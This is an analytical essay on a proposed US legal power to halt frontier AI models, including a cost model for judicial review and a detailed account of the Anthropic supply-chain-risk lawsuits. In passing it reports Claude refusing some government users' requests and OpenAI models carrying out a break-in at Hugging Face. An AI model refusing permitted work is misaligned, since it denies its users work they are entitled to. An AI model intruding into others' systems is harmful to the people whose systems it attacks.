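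(1 − *q*)*sW* > *qdH*

This example uses invented figures. Officials are right four times out of five, and judges catch half of the mistakes. An unjustified halt costs $500 million, the same as the 45-day halt in the earlier example.

| | Quick judge, lower danger | Slow judge, higher danger |
|---|---|---|
| Justified share, *q* | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mistakes stopped, *s* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost of an unjustified halt, *W* | $500 million | $500 million |
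| Delay, *d* | 1 day | 10 days |
| Harm per day, *H* | $20 million | $100 million |
| Average saving from the judge | $50 million | $50 million |
| Average cost of delay | $16 million | $800 million |
| Does prior approval pay? | Yes | No |

The columns differ only in the delay and the daily harm, but that is enough to reverse the answer. With the other numbers fixed, prior approval is worth requiring as long as the delay in days (*d*) times the expected daily harm (*H*) is below $62.5 million. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 million a day, so the judge could take about two months. If the chance is one in a hundred and the damage is $100 billion, the expected harm is $1 billion a day, and the judge has about an hour and a half.

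The other numbers matter less than *H*, at least within plausible ranges. The limit would rise to $250 million if officials were right only half the time and fall to about $13 million if they were right 95% of the time, a nineteen-fold difference. *H* differs a thousandfold between the two dangers above.

The formula probably undercounts one benefit of judges, because it leaves out bad requests that officials never make for fear of losing. It also assumes that judges never refuse a justified halt, which is the mistake Calvin and Hashim fear most. If a wrongful refusal causes an average of $10 billion in harm and judges refuse 1% of justified halts, the average cost of prior approval rises by $80 million. That is more than the $50 million the judge saves, even if every ruling is instant. So for the worst dangers, the standard of proof may matter more than how quickly the court rules.

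ARI's plan avoids the initial delay and makes some mistakes cheaper. If the $500 million builds up evenly over 45 days, a three-day halt costs Alder about $33 million. The cost could be much higher if those three days included a product launch. An official who wanted only to spoil the launch could issue the order, let it lapse after 72 hours and never face a judge. The FRONTIER Act would at least bar a second provisional order on the same facts, but ARI's blueprint includes no such rule.

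## The case for limiting government power before adding to it

ARI's plan would let an official disrupt a product launch without going before a judge. Some critics think federal officials can already do too much damage of this kind, and that Congress should limit their existing powers before adding another. These critics have in mind cases from the first half of 2026, when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shuts a firm out of defense work, and the Commerce Department used export law against two of Anthropic's models.

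These critics include the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank; the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that defends civil liberties online; and Techdirt, a technology policy blog. Cato worries mainly about power without rules, EFF about free speech and equal treatment, and Techdirt about who gets to talk to officials. They wrote mostly about the actions against Anthropic, not the halt bills, so applying their arguments to a halt power takes some interpretation.

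### Why emergency powers tend to grow

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills before a strike could stop production. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that the framers of the Constitution probably suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies".

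*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) argues that this has now happened. In the first year of his second term, President Trump issued roughly as many emergency orders as any of his recent predecessors did in an entire presidency, even excluding orders under a sanctions law that presidents use routinely. The count is rough because it covers executive orders and proclamations that contain the word "emergency", and it misses emergency actions by agencies.

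Jackson's opinion is hard to use against a halt law, because Truman had acted without a statute and Jackson thought Congress could grant emergency powers easily and safely when a crisis called for them. He objected to a president controlling such powers alone, so his warning applies more to a Secretary who issues, reviews and renews halt orders than to Congress creating the power.

The members of Congress who pass a halt law will not choose the officials who use it. A new president will take office in January 2029 and appoint a new Secretary of Commerce. Lawfare notes that laws tend to stay on the books unless they contain an expiry date, and putting an end date on each order does not make the power itself expire. Unless somebody raises the threshold, the power may also cover more developers over time, because more of them will train models with over 10^26 operations as computing gets cheaper.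 Officials also find new uses for old laws. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. According to a Lawfare podcast, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to use it to get Anthropic's model Claude without the company's restrictions.

The official who holds an emergency power also decides, at least at first, whether there is an emergency. In January 2025 President Trump declared a national energy emergency, saying the country produced too little energy. As Diamond points out, the same administration was trying to block wind farms, which makes little sense if the problem is a shortage. A halt law could do better because the bills define their triggers, unlike the law on national emergencies. But a Secretary would still have to judge whether a risk was "impending". As more models become good at hacking, a Secretary who wants to find an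 emergency will usually be able to point to a plausible one.

### Threats that never become orders

A developer may give in to the threat of a halt order even if the government never issues one. Suppose the Secretary privately tells Alder that a halt is possible unless it drops a feature the administration dislikes. Alder's lawyers think there is a 10% chance of an order, which would cost the company $500 million. The expected loss is $50 million, so Alder has a financial reason to agree to any demand that costs less than that. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts generally review only final agency actions, and the Secretary has produced no order, finding, or record for a judge to review. Congress won't hear about the threat either if both sides keep quiet.

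The James Madison Institute similarly argues that officials who vet models before release can extract concessions because they control the developer's access to revenue, and that initially sensible demands can later restrict speech. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the export controls on Anthropic an "implicit threat" to all future frontier models. It noted that OpenAI afterwards "voluntarily" limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The timing suggests that OpenAI felt pressured, but it may have agreed because it shared the government's security concerns. Developers also sometimes refuse government demands, as Anthropic did when it kept its restrictions after Hegseth's threat and was punished by other means.

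Courts can review some threats by officials. A June court brief by the free-speech group FIRE (2026), joined by EFF and Cato, cites two Supreme Court decisions holding that officials may not use threats of legal sanctions to suppress speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had warned distributors about books it considered objectionable, and in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA said a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop it.

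But the threatened companies did not bring either case. The publishers sued after distributors stopped selling their books, and the NRA sued after insurers cut ties with it. When an official threatens Alder directly, there may be no third party with both a strong reason to sue and evidence of what the official said. Alder could sue, but it would have little reason to if it had just given in to avoid a conflict with the government. The First Amendment would also be less help if the demand had nothing to do with speech, such as one to buy chips from a favoured supplier.

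### Sanctions without clear rules

Londoño argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Cato, October 2026) that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, which puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. He considers limits on the government as urgent as limits on the companies.

He had set out the reasoning more fully in July, in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026). He points out that the administration's June executive order described its testing programme for frontier models as voluntary and not a licensing scheme. The government then restricted Anthropic's models under a law that developers had not expected it to use. Nobody had published standards for when a model was too dangerous to release or safe enough. Other developers could reasonably conclude that they needed the government's approval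 anyway. Londoño argues that this created a licensing system without the protections that a licensing law would normally provide, such as public reasons, a chance to appeal and limits set by Congress. He dislikes the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs before sale and would not want to copy it for AI, but he thinks the informal system may be worse.

Londoño's claim that developers who refuse the tests will probably face retaliation is weaker. He cites Anthropic's account that the company had worked with officials to test the model before they restricted it. The episode is therefore better evidence that cooperation does not protect a developer than that refusal brings punishment. That is still a serious problem, because a company cannot follow a rule it cannot know.

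*Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier 2026), also published by Cato, breaks this objection into four requirements. People must be able to know the rules, the rules must exist before officials enforce them, officials must have clear authority, and they must treat like cases alike. A carefully written halt law could largely meet the first three, but the fourth depends on whether the Secretary treats Alder and Birch the same way when they have the same flaw.

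Both Cato writers would accept legislation. Frazier wants Congress to pass a framework for governing AI. Londoño, in a July article, asks for a statute that covers only significant risks and subjects regulators to oversight and constitutional checks. The Cato Institute also suggested, in an analysis of a federal bill that relies on private auditors, that standards be content-neutral and limited to a list of catastrophic harms. These conditions leave room for a narrow halt power, but they fit badly with a 45-day order that courts mostly cannot review.

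*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) also welcomes a voluntary arrangement, calling an October agreement between the White House and leading AI companies "in many ways a positive step". This is hard to reconcile with Londoño's July argument, because the White House still held the powers that had made its earlier voluntary programme feel compulsory. Publishing the terms would help a little. In August, after reports that the White House would keep its testing framework secret, the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* (2026) said in its title that a voluntary, unpublished framework "Won’t Reassure Anyone". But companies would also need to know that they could safely refuse to take part.

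### Free speech and equal treatment

EFF starts from the public's right to publish and use software. Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, recall EFF's 1990s challenge to export controls on encryption, which helped establish that computer code is speech. EFF represented Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who needed a government licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled the licensing scheme unconstitutional, partly because it gave officials too much discretion and gave applicants no prompt route to a judge. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling, so the precedent is weaker than the slogan "code is speech" suggests.

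The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Bernstein wrote his code partly so that other cryptographers could read it, but people don't read model weights to learn what a developer thinks. FIRE and its allies instead argue in their brief that developers express their values when they decide what a model will say and refuse to say. This argument is persuasive when officials object to a model's opinions, but much less so when they halt a model because it can break into hospital computer systems, since that order is aimed at what the model can do. A developer with a plausible speech claim might still gain time, because the FRONTIER Act lets courts hear certain constitutional claims before a final order.

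EFF's other objection does not depend on treating models as speech. EFF argues that the government imposed strict controls on Anthropic's models while leaving rivals with similar hacking abilities under a voluntary scheme. It also says the controls kept security teams from using the best tools to fix their own systems. EFF's view that the danger was overhyped looks less convincing after the Hugging Face break-in a month later. But OpenAI's models carried out that break-in, which supports EFF's point that the danger was not confined to one company.

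EFF would accept limited rules if the cybersecurity risks turn out to justify them. The rules would have to respond to real risks, apply evenly and burden developers no more than necessary to protect the public. A halt law that met this standard would have to require the Secretary to explain why a narrower restriction would not work and why a rival's similar model could stay available. EFF's concern about equal treatment would apply even if the Secretary had no wish to punish anyone, so it is useful when nobody can prove a motive.

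### Access to officials

Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, doubts that AI policy on paper is what powerful investors care about. His main example is Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists who backed Trump in 2024 and said that Biden's policies threatened AI. On the podcast where they explained their choice, they complained that Biden would not meet them and described a three-hour dinner with Trump. When Trump's administration restricted models in June 2026, Masnick could find no public sign that they regretted backing him. He also quotes the investor Jason Calacanis as saying that business people "much prefer bending the knee" to having their calls ignored.

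This is weak evidence about motives. Calacanis said he was explaining other people's views, and Andreessen and Horowitz may have had other reasons for staying quiet, including a belief that the new models were dangerous. Masnick's argument is stronger when it relies on Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House. Ball wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model released. A developer can then learn what officials want only by asking them, so access to officials is valuable whatever anyone's motives are.

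Access could also matter under a detailed halt law. The FRONTIER Act sets no minimum warning period, so the government could give a friendly developer a week to fix its model quietly and an unfriendly one only an afternoon, and each warning might look reasonable on its own.

Techdirt offers no legal remedy for this. In an earlier article, *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (Masnick, 2026), Masnick told Amodei, who had just published a plan for regulating AI, to be careful what he asked for. He also argued that the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on TikTok lets the government ban any technology by citing national security. That overstates the ruling, which upheld an act of Congress about a foreign-controlled app and relied on evidence about data collection. Masnick does not say what halt law, if any, he would accept. A reader persuaded by his argument might at least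 want officials to publish their contacts with developers and give every developer the same notice.

### What refusing a new law would leave in place

The best reply to all these critics is LawAI's point that, without a dedicated law, the government falls back on laws not designed for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes export controls and supply chain designations as "ad hoc legal contortions", and says that without legislation the government has no other effective way to regulate AI companies. If Congress refuses to pass a halt law, officials can still use these older powers or threaten developers with them. The defense policy publication War on the Rocks adds that a structured process is necessary even when the government's technical case is sound, so the reply does not require proof that officials acted in bad faith.

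The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to courts and a way for Congress to override the decision. This would meet many of Cato's demands. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, recommends avoiding heavy regulation for now while giving governments the information and legal authority they might need later. But even an unused power can do harm if officials can threaten to use it. A government that wants to keep its options open would therefore have to make it difficult for officials to threaten restrictions as well as to order them.

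A new halt law would also improve on existing laws only if officials had to use it, and Anthropic's draft would let them keep using export controls instead. Congress could prevent this by making the halt law the only way to stop a model because of catastrophic risk. Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown* would then help the developer, because he considered presidential power weakest when a president acts against the will of Congress.

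An exclusivity clause can fail. In 1978 Congress made a set of surveillance laws the only legal basis for intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush authorised wiretaps outside those laws, and his lawyers argued that Congress had permitted them when it voted to authorise military force. The public did not learn of the programme for four years. A halted model would be much harder to hide, so a developer could at least challenge the order immediately.

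Limiting the old powers first, as some critics would prefer, may not be politically possible. Diamond expects President Trump to veto almost any bill that reduces his emergency authority. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that new AI legislation will also have to survive a presidential veto, and sees this as an opportunity for light-touch rules. A bill that grants a narrow halt power while restricting the older ones would give the president something in return for signing. Critics would have to decide whether those restrictions were worth a new power that later administrations would inherit.

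## Whether courts can detect a pretext

Most proposals for a halt power rely on judges to stop an official who misuses it. The closest test of that safeguard so far is the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In 2026 two federal courts reached opposite conclusions in the dispute. In August a judge in San Francisco found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a nearly identical designation, holding that the Pentagon had acted for a lawful reason, Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

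### The contract dispute

American intelligence and defense agencies started using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, and the arrangement went well for more than a year. Judge Rita Lin sets out the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software selects and attacks targets by itself.

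In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons on its own, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He negotiated by email for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

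Both sides also argued in public. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts. Amodei published an essay and gave a newspaper interview about surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

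### The actions of 27 February and 3 March

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" in his own post. He directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and forbade every company that does business with the military to have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

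The formal findings came after the posts, which went out on a Friday. Michael's four-page risk memo is dated the following Monday, and Hegseth made the designation on Tuesday 3 March.

He made two designations, under separate procurement laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets federal agencies exclude information technology that poses a security risk. Lawfare identified only one earlier public use of either power, so judges had almost no precedent for how officials should use them.

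### Two lawsuits

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March. It had to file separate suits because only the federal appeals court in Washington can review a designation under the 2018 Act (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Cir. 2026). That court considered only the section 4713 designation. In San Francisco, Judge Lin considered the president's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the designation under section 3252.

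The early rulings differed. Lin blocked the actions before her on 26 March. On 8 April the Washington judges declined to suspend the other designation, according to the case history in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. They agreed to expedite the case but decided it 200 days after Anthropic had filed it. By then, a provisional order and a first final order under the FRONTIER Act would both have expired.

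### How judges test an official's stated reason

Judges rarely investigate what an official was really thinking. They look beyond the agency's record only when there is strong evidence of bad faith.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court did look beyond the official's stated reason. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had added a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Documents from the lawsuit showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his tenure and that his staff had gone from agency to agency looking for one that would request it. By five votes to four, the Court found the explanation "contrived" and sent the decision back to the Commerce Department, which dropped the question because it needed to print the forms. The challengers had waited 15 months for the ruling.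 The Court also said that a judge may not reject an official's stated reason merely because the official had other, unstated reasons.

The Court had been far more deferential a year earlier in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018). As a candidate, Trump had called for a "total and complete shutdown" of Muslims entering the country. As president, he cited security when he restricted entry from several countries, most of them with Muslim majorities. The Court considered his earlier statements but upheld the restrictions, again by five votes to four, because security concerns unrelated to religion could reasonably explain them. It gave weight to an earlier review by several agencies. A government lawyer defending a halt order would certainly cite the case, but it is an imperfect guide to how courts should treat an American company, because it was about admitting foreigners, where presidents have unusually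 wide power.

A claim of First Amendment retaliation makes the official's motive part of the legal test. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could then win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not just that it could have. This test is much harder for the government to meet than the one in *Trump v. Hawaii*, under which a plausible security reason may be enough.

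### Why Judge Lin found a pretext

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had retaliated unlawfully, denied Anthropic due process and breached section 3252, and she concluded that its stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. The main claim she rejected was that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Much of the evidence was officials' own words. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin treated this passage as direct evidence that the company's speech had motivated the designation. The two social media posts also attacked Anthropic's attitude and ideology.

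The timing suggested that the Pentagon had written its reasons to fit a decision it had already made. Hegseth announced the designation before Michael finished the risk memo. Lin found no sign in the record that anyone at the Pentagon had considered Anthropic a supply chain risk before the dispute became public.

Officials also kept acting as if they trusted the company. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which implied that Claude was essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

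The government then changed its account of the danger. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Michael dropped the claim in his next declaration, a week later. The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might instead hide something harmful in a future version, but the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it.

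Lin also relied on the breadth of the actions and the steps officials had skipped. The president's order covered agencies with no role in national security, and the government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. Section 3252 required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he discussed none in his letters. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

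Officials had made this pretext unusually easy to find. Lin contrasted the case with an earlier one about federal employees' unions, in which an appeals court found no retaliation because the hostile remarks appeared only in talking points accompanying the president's order, not in the order itself. A more careful official could stay off social media, get the findings written first and wait a few weeks before acting. A judge would then have little evidence of pretext beyond any contradictory behaviour.

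### The government's case

Both courts accepted that the Pentagon can choose its suppliers. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, had filed a brief supporting the government in Washington. The day after Lin's ruling, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a company supplies essential AI but keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander planning an operation needs to know that the software will work. If a supplier's executives can decide that a lawful mission breaks their terms, they gain some influence over a decision that belongs to elected leaders and their appointees. This argument holds even if Anthropic was right about the dangers of surveillance and autonomous weapons.

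The Pentagon had some grounds for worrying about reliability. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had refused some requests from government users. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them for permission, in real time, whenever it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions.

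Lin answered each of these points. The refusals the government kept citing occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the military operation. The offer to allow exceptions was a concession, since the contract would otherwise have allowed none. These answers make sabotage seem far-fetched, but a general might still prefer a supplier that he never has to ask for an exception.

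Testing can't fully settle the matter either, because testers can try only a small fraction of the situations in which a model will be used. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at the May hearing in Washington, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin pointed out that this is true of every developer's models. The government could reply that a buyer has to rely more on trust in the seller when nobody can fully inspect the product, and that it had stopped trusting this seller.

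The Pentagon might also have remained exposed if it had only ended its own contracts, because other contractors could still build Claude into the systems they sell it. A designation prevents that. Lin replied that Michael's memo did not mention this problem and that ordinary procurement rules seemed to offer ways to deal with it.

The government's best argument about motive is that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only after the company refused the contract term. The government said it would have made the same assessment if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin answered that the restrictions had been in place for two years without causing concern. But for most of that time the Pentagon had not been asking Anthropic to remove them, so those two years do not show how it would have reacted to a private refusal.

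Hegseth's ultimatum also helps the government here. He offered to drop the threat if Anthropic signed, even though Amodei had already criticised the Pentagon's position in public, which suggests the refusal mattered a great deal. But the offer also makes a real fear of sabotage less believable, because a company planning sabotage could have signed.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation

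On 25 September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, rejected all of Anthropic's challenges. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. It relied on the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, the tasks Claude had refused, and the disagreement about the overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

The wording of the 2018 Act made this easier. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin took that to mean covert attacks, not open disagreement about a contract. Section 4713 refers instead to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to disrupt its use. The majority could therefore uphold the designation without deciding that Anthropic was an enemy. On that reading, the government has much less need to make a false claim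 that a supplier is hostile. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic says the ruling gives the Secretary power over contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive".

On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. The same judges had already described the refusal as the impetus for the designation in their April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprinted. The majority's reasoning is a reasonable answer to the claim that the government punished Anthropic for its general politics, but a weaker answer to Lin's finding, which was about Anthropic's public criticism of this particular demand. Michael had cited the company's conduct in the press as a reason for the designation, so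 it is hard to say that the criticism played no part. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had explained in March that a retaliation claim could succeed even if refusing the terms did not count as speech.

The judges also disagreed about notice. The 2018 Act normally requires officials to warn a supplier and hear its response before designating it, but allows them to delay this in urgent national security cases. The majority found that the Pentagon had told Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to object. According to Anthropic's brief (2026), the notice arrived on 4 March and the determination only on 19 March. Lin found that the government had shown no urgency in her case. She relied partly on an August decision in which the D.C. Circuit itself had required advance notice before the Pentagon could label Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors,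 a "Chinese military company".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, according to Clearinghouse, she did not think the Act's definition of a supply chain risk covered Anthropic. One argument for that reading is that the phrase "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious tampering. Courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the specific ones before it, and a supplier that states its terms openly has little in common with a saboteur. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

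### Why the courts disagreed

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement law | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Actions under review | The president's order, the ban on commercial dealings and one designation | One designation |
| Why the government acted | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
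| Notice | The Pentagon had to give it first | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Cancelled the designation and blocked the wider bans | Left the designation in force |

In April, AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* suggested that the two statutes partly explained the early rulings. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported that the government made a similar argument to the D.C. Circuit after Lin's August decision. The government said the designations were "distinct agency actions", so losing one case did not mean it should lose the other.

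But the First Amendment is the same in both courts, so the statutes cannot explain the disagreement about speech. The range of actions under review probably explains some of it. Lin's case included a ban on all commercial dealings, which nobody could defend legally, and she saw it as an attempt to make an example of Anthropic. The Washington judges were reviewing only a decision about what the military and its contractors could buy, which looks much more like ordinary management.

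Deference probably explains much of the rest. Both courts accepted that the Pentagon knows more about military risk than judges do. Lin thought even the greatest deference required some specific reason to suspect sabotage. The majority was willing to let the Secretary act on uncertainty about whether a new technology would do what the military needed. A judge who takes the majority's view has less reason to look for a hidden motive, because the stated one seems good enough.

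Trump, Hegseth and Michael had all said in writing why they were angry with Anthropic, so the courts' disagreement did not come from one court finding a secret that the other missed. The difficult part was deciding which of their reasons had led to the designation and whether that reason was lawful.

Anthropic's victory in August was also incomplete. A week later, Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) noted in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* that the ruling left the second designation standing. Lin had removed the wider bans, but the company stayed shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain. If officials can use two laws to reach much the same result, a developer may have to win a separate challenge under each.

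### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicted with Supreme Court precedent and the D.C. Circuit's own earlier rulings. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the petition's argument that American companies would risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves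 contractors less certain about where they stand.

On 20 November, before the full D.C. Circuit had decided whether to rehear Anthropic's case, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive. These cases show that the court is willing to step in, but three in eight years is a small sample, and appeals courts refuse most petitions for rehearing by the full court.

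### Retaliation claims under the FRONTIER Act

The outcome in Washington matters for a future halt law because the FRONTIER Act would send challenges only to the federal courts there, where trial judges must follow the D.C. Circuit. Alder, the imaginary developer, would therefore have to argue under the decision that Anthropic lost, and could cite Lin's decision only for its reasoning.

Part of the September ruling would not apply to Alder. The Commerce Department would be regulating the company instead of buying from it, so it could not defend a halt by saying that Alder had refused its contract terms. Lin drew the same distinction when she held that the government had gone beyond its role as a customer. The majority's deference on security would be a bigger problem for Alder, because a judge could easily extend it to predictions about a dangerous model.

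Alder's case would also be harder than Anthropic's because, in the earlier example of a pretext, the flaw in Alder's model is real and Birch's model shares it. *Department of Commerce v. New York* gives Alder limited help, because the stated reason is true and a judge may not reject it just because the Secretary had another. A retaliation claim is more promising. The Secretary would have to prove that Alder's model would have been halted anyway, and the decision to leave Birch's model alone is good evidence against that.

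The government might ask courts to apply a stricter rule from cases about arrests. In *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), the Supreme Court held that people whom the police had good reason to arrest generally cannot sue for retaliation. It made an exception for people who can show that the police usually don't arrest others for the same conduct. Under that rule, the comparison with Birch would be almost essential to Alder's case rather than just useful, and Alder might not know that Birch's model had failed the same test. If the Secretary disliked Alder for a reason unconnected with speech, such as its choice of chip supplier, Alder would have no retaliation claim.

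Alder might also have to wait before making the claim. Section 8(k)(7) of the July bill exempts some constitutional claims from the general rule that courts cannot act before a final order. It expressly covers claims that section 8 is unconstitutional, or that the Secretary's structure or authority is unconstitutional. Alder would instead accept that the section is valid and that the Secretary has authority to issue halt orders, but argue that the Secretary issued this one for a forbidden reason.

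Alder's lawyers could argue that the Constitution gives no official the authority to punish speech, so a retaliatory order is by definition beyond the Secretary's authority. But this argument would turn every constitutional complaint about an order into a complaint about authority, and the drafters would then have had no reason to list particular kinds of claim.

The wording also resembles a distinction the Supreme Court drew in *Axon Enterprise v. Federal Trade Commission* (2023). The Court let companies go straight to a trial court with claims that an agency's basic structure was unconstitutional, because a later ruling cannot undo the harm of being subjected to an illegitimate process. It contrasted these claims with ordinary objections to how an agency had handled a particular case, which normally have to wait. A retaliation claim is closer to these ordinary objections. On the bill's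 present wording, a judge would more likely than not make Alder wait for a final order.

A judge might hesitate to do that if the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, because no final order ever comes and Alder's claim is lost instead of delayed. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court said that Congress must be very clear if it wants to deny people any court for a constitutional claim. It later held, in *Elgin v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), that this rule does not apply when Congress merely directs such claims to a particular court. Alder could argue that a lapsed order falls under *Webster*, and would have a good chance of persuading a judge to read the exception generously. But on the first day of the halt, a final order would still be possible, so Alder could not know whether it would be able to make this argument. Nor could it recover its losses from the Secretary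 afterwards, because the Court ruled out damages claims against federal officials for First Amendment retaliation in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022).

Alder might not get its model back quickly even if it wins. As Lin noted, the D.C. Circuit found that the government had broken procedural rules in the Hesai case and two earlier ones, but it left the designations in force when it sent them back for officials to correct. A judge who found a similar fault in the order against Alder might do the same. Alder would do better to prove retaliation, because officials cannot fix an order with an unlawful purpose by explaining it better.

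The sponsors could settle the timing issue by amending section 8(k)(7) to include claims that a particular order violates the Constitution. But many halted developers would then allege retaliation to get into court early. Most leading AI companies have criticised the government, so the allegation would be easy to make. Congress could limit this by requiring specific evidence of retaliation, such as a hostile statement or the government's failure to halt a rival's model, before a judge could suspend a provisional order. Anthropic would have met that requirement with the president's and Hegseth's posts. A developer would find it harder to meet if the Secretary had kept quiet.

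## What the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models shows

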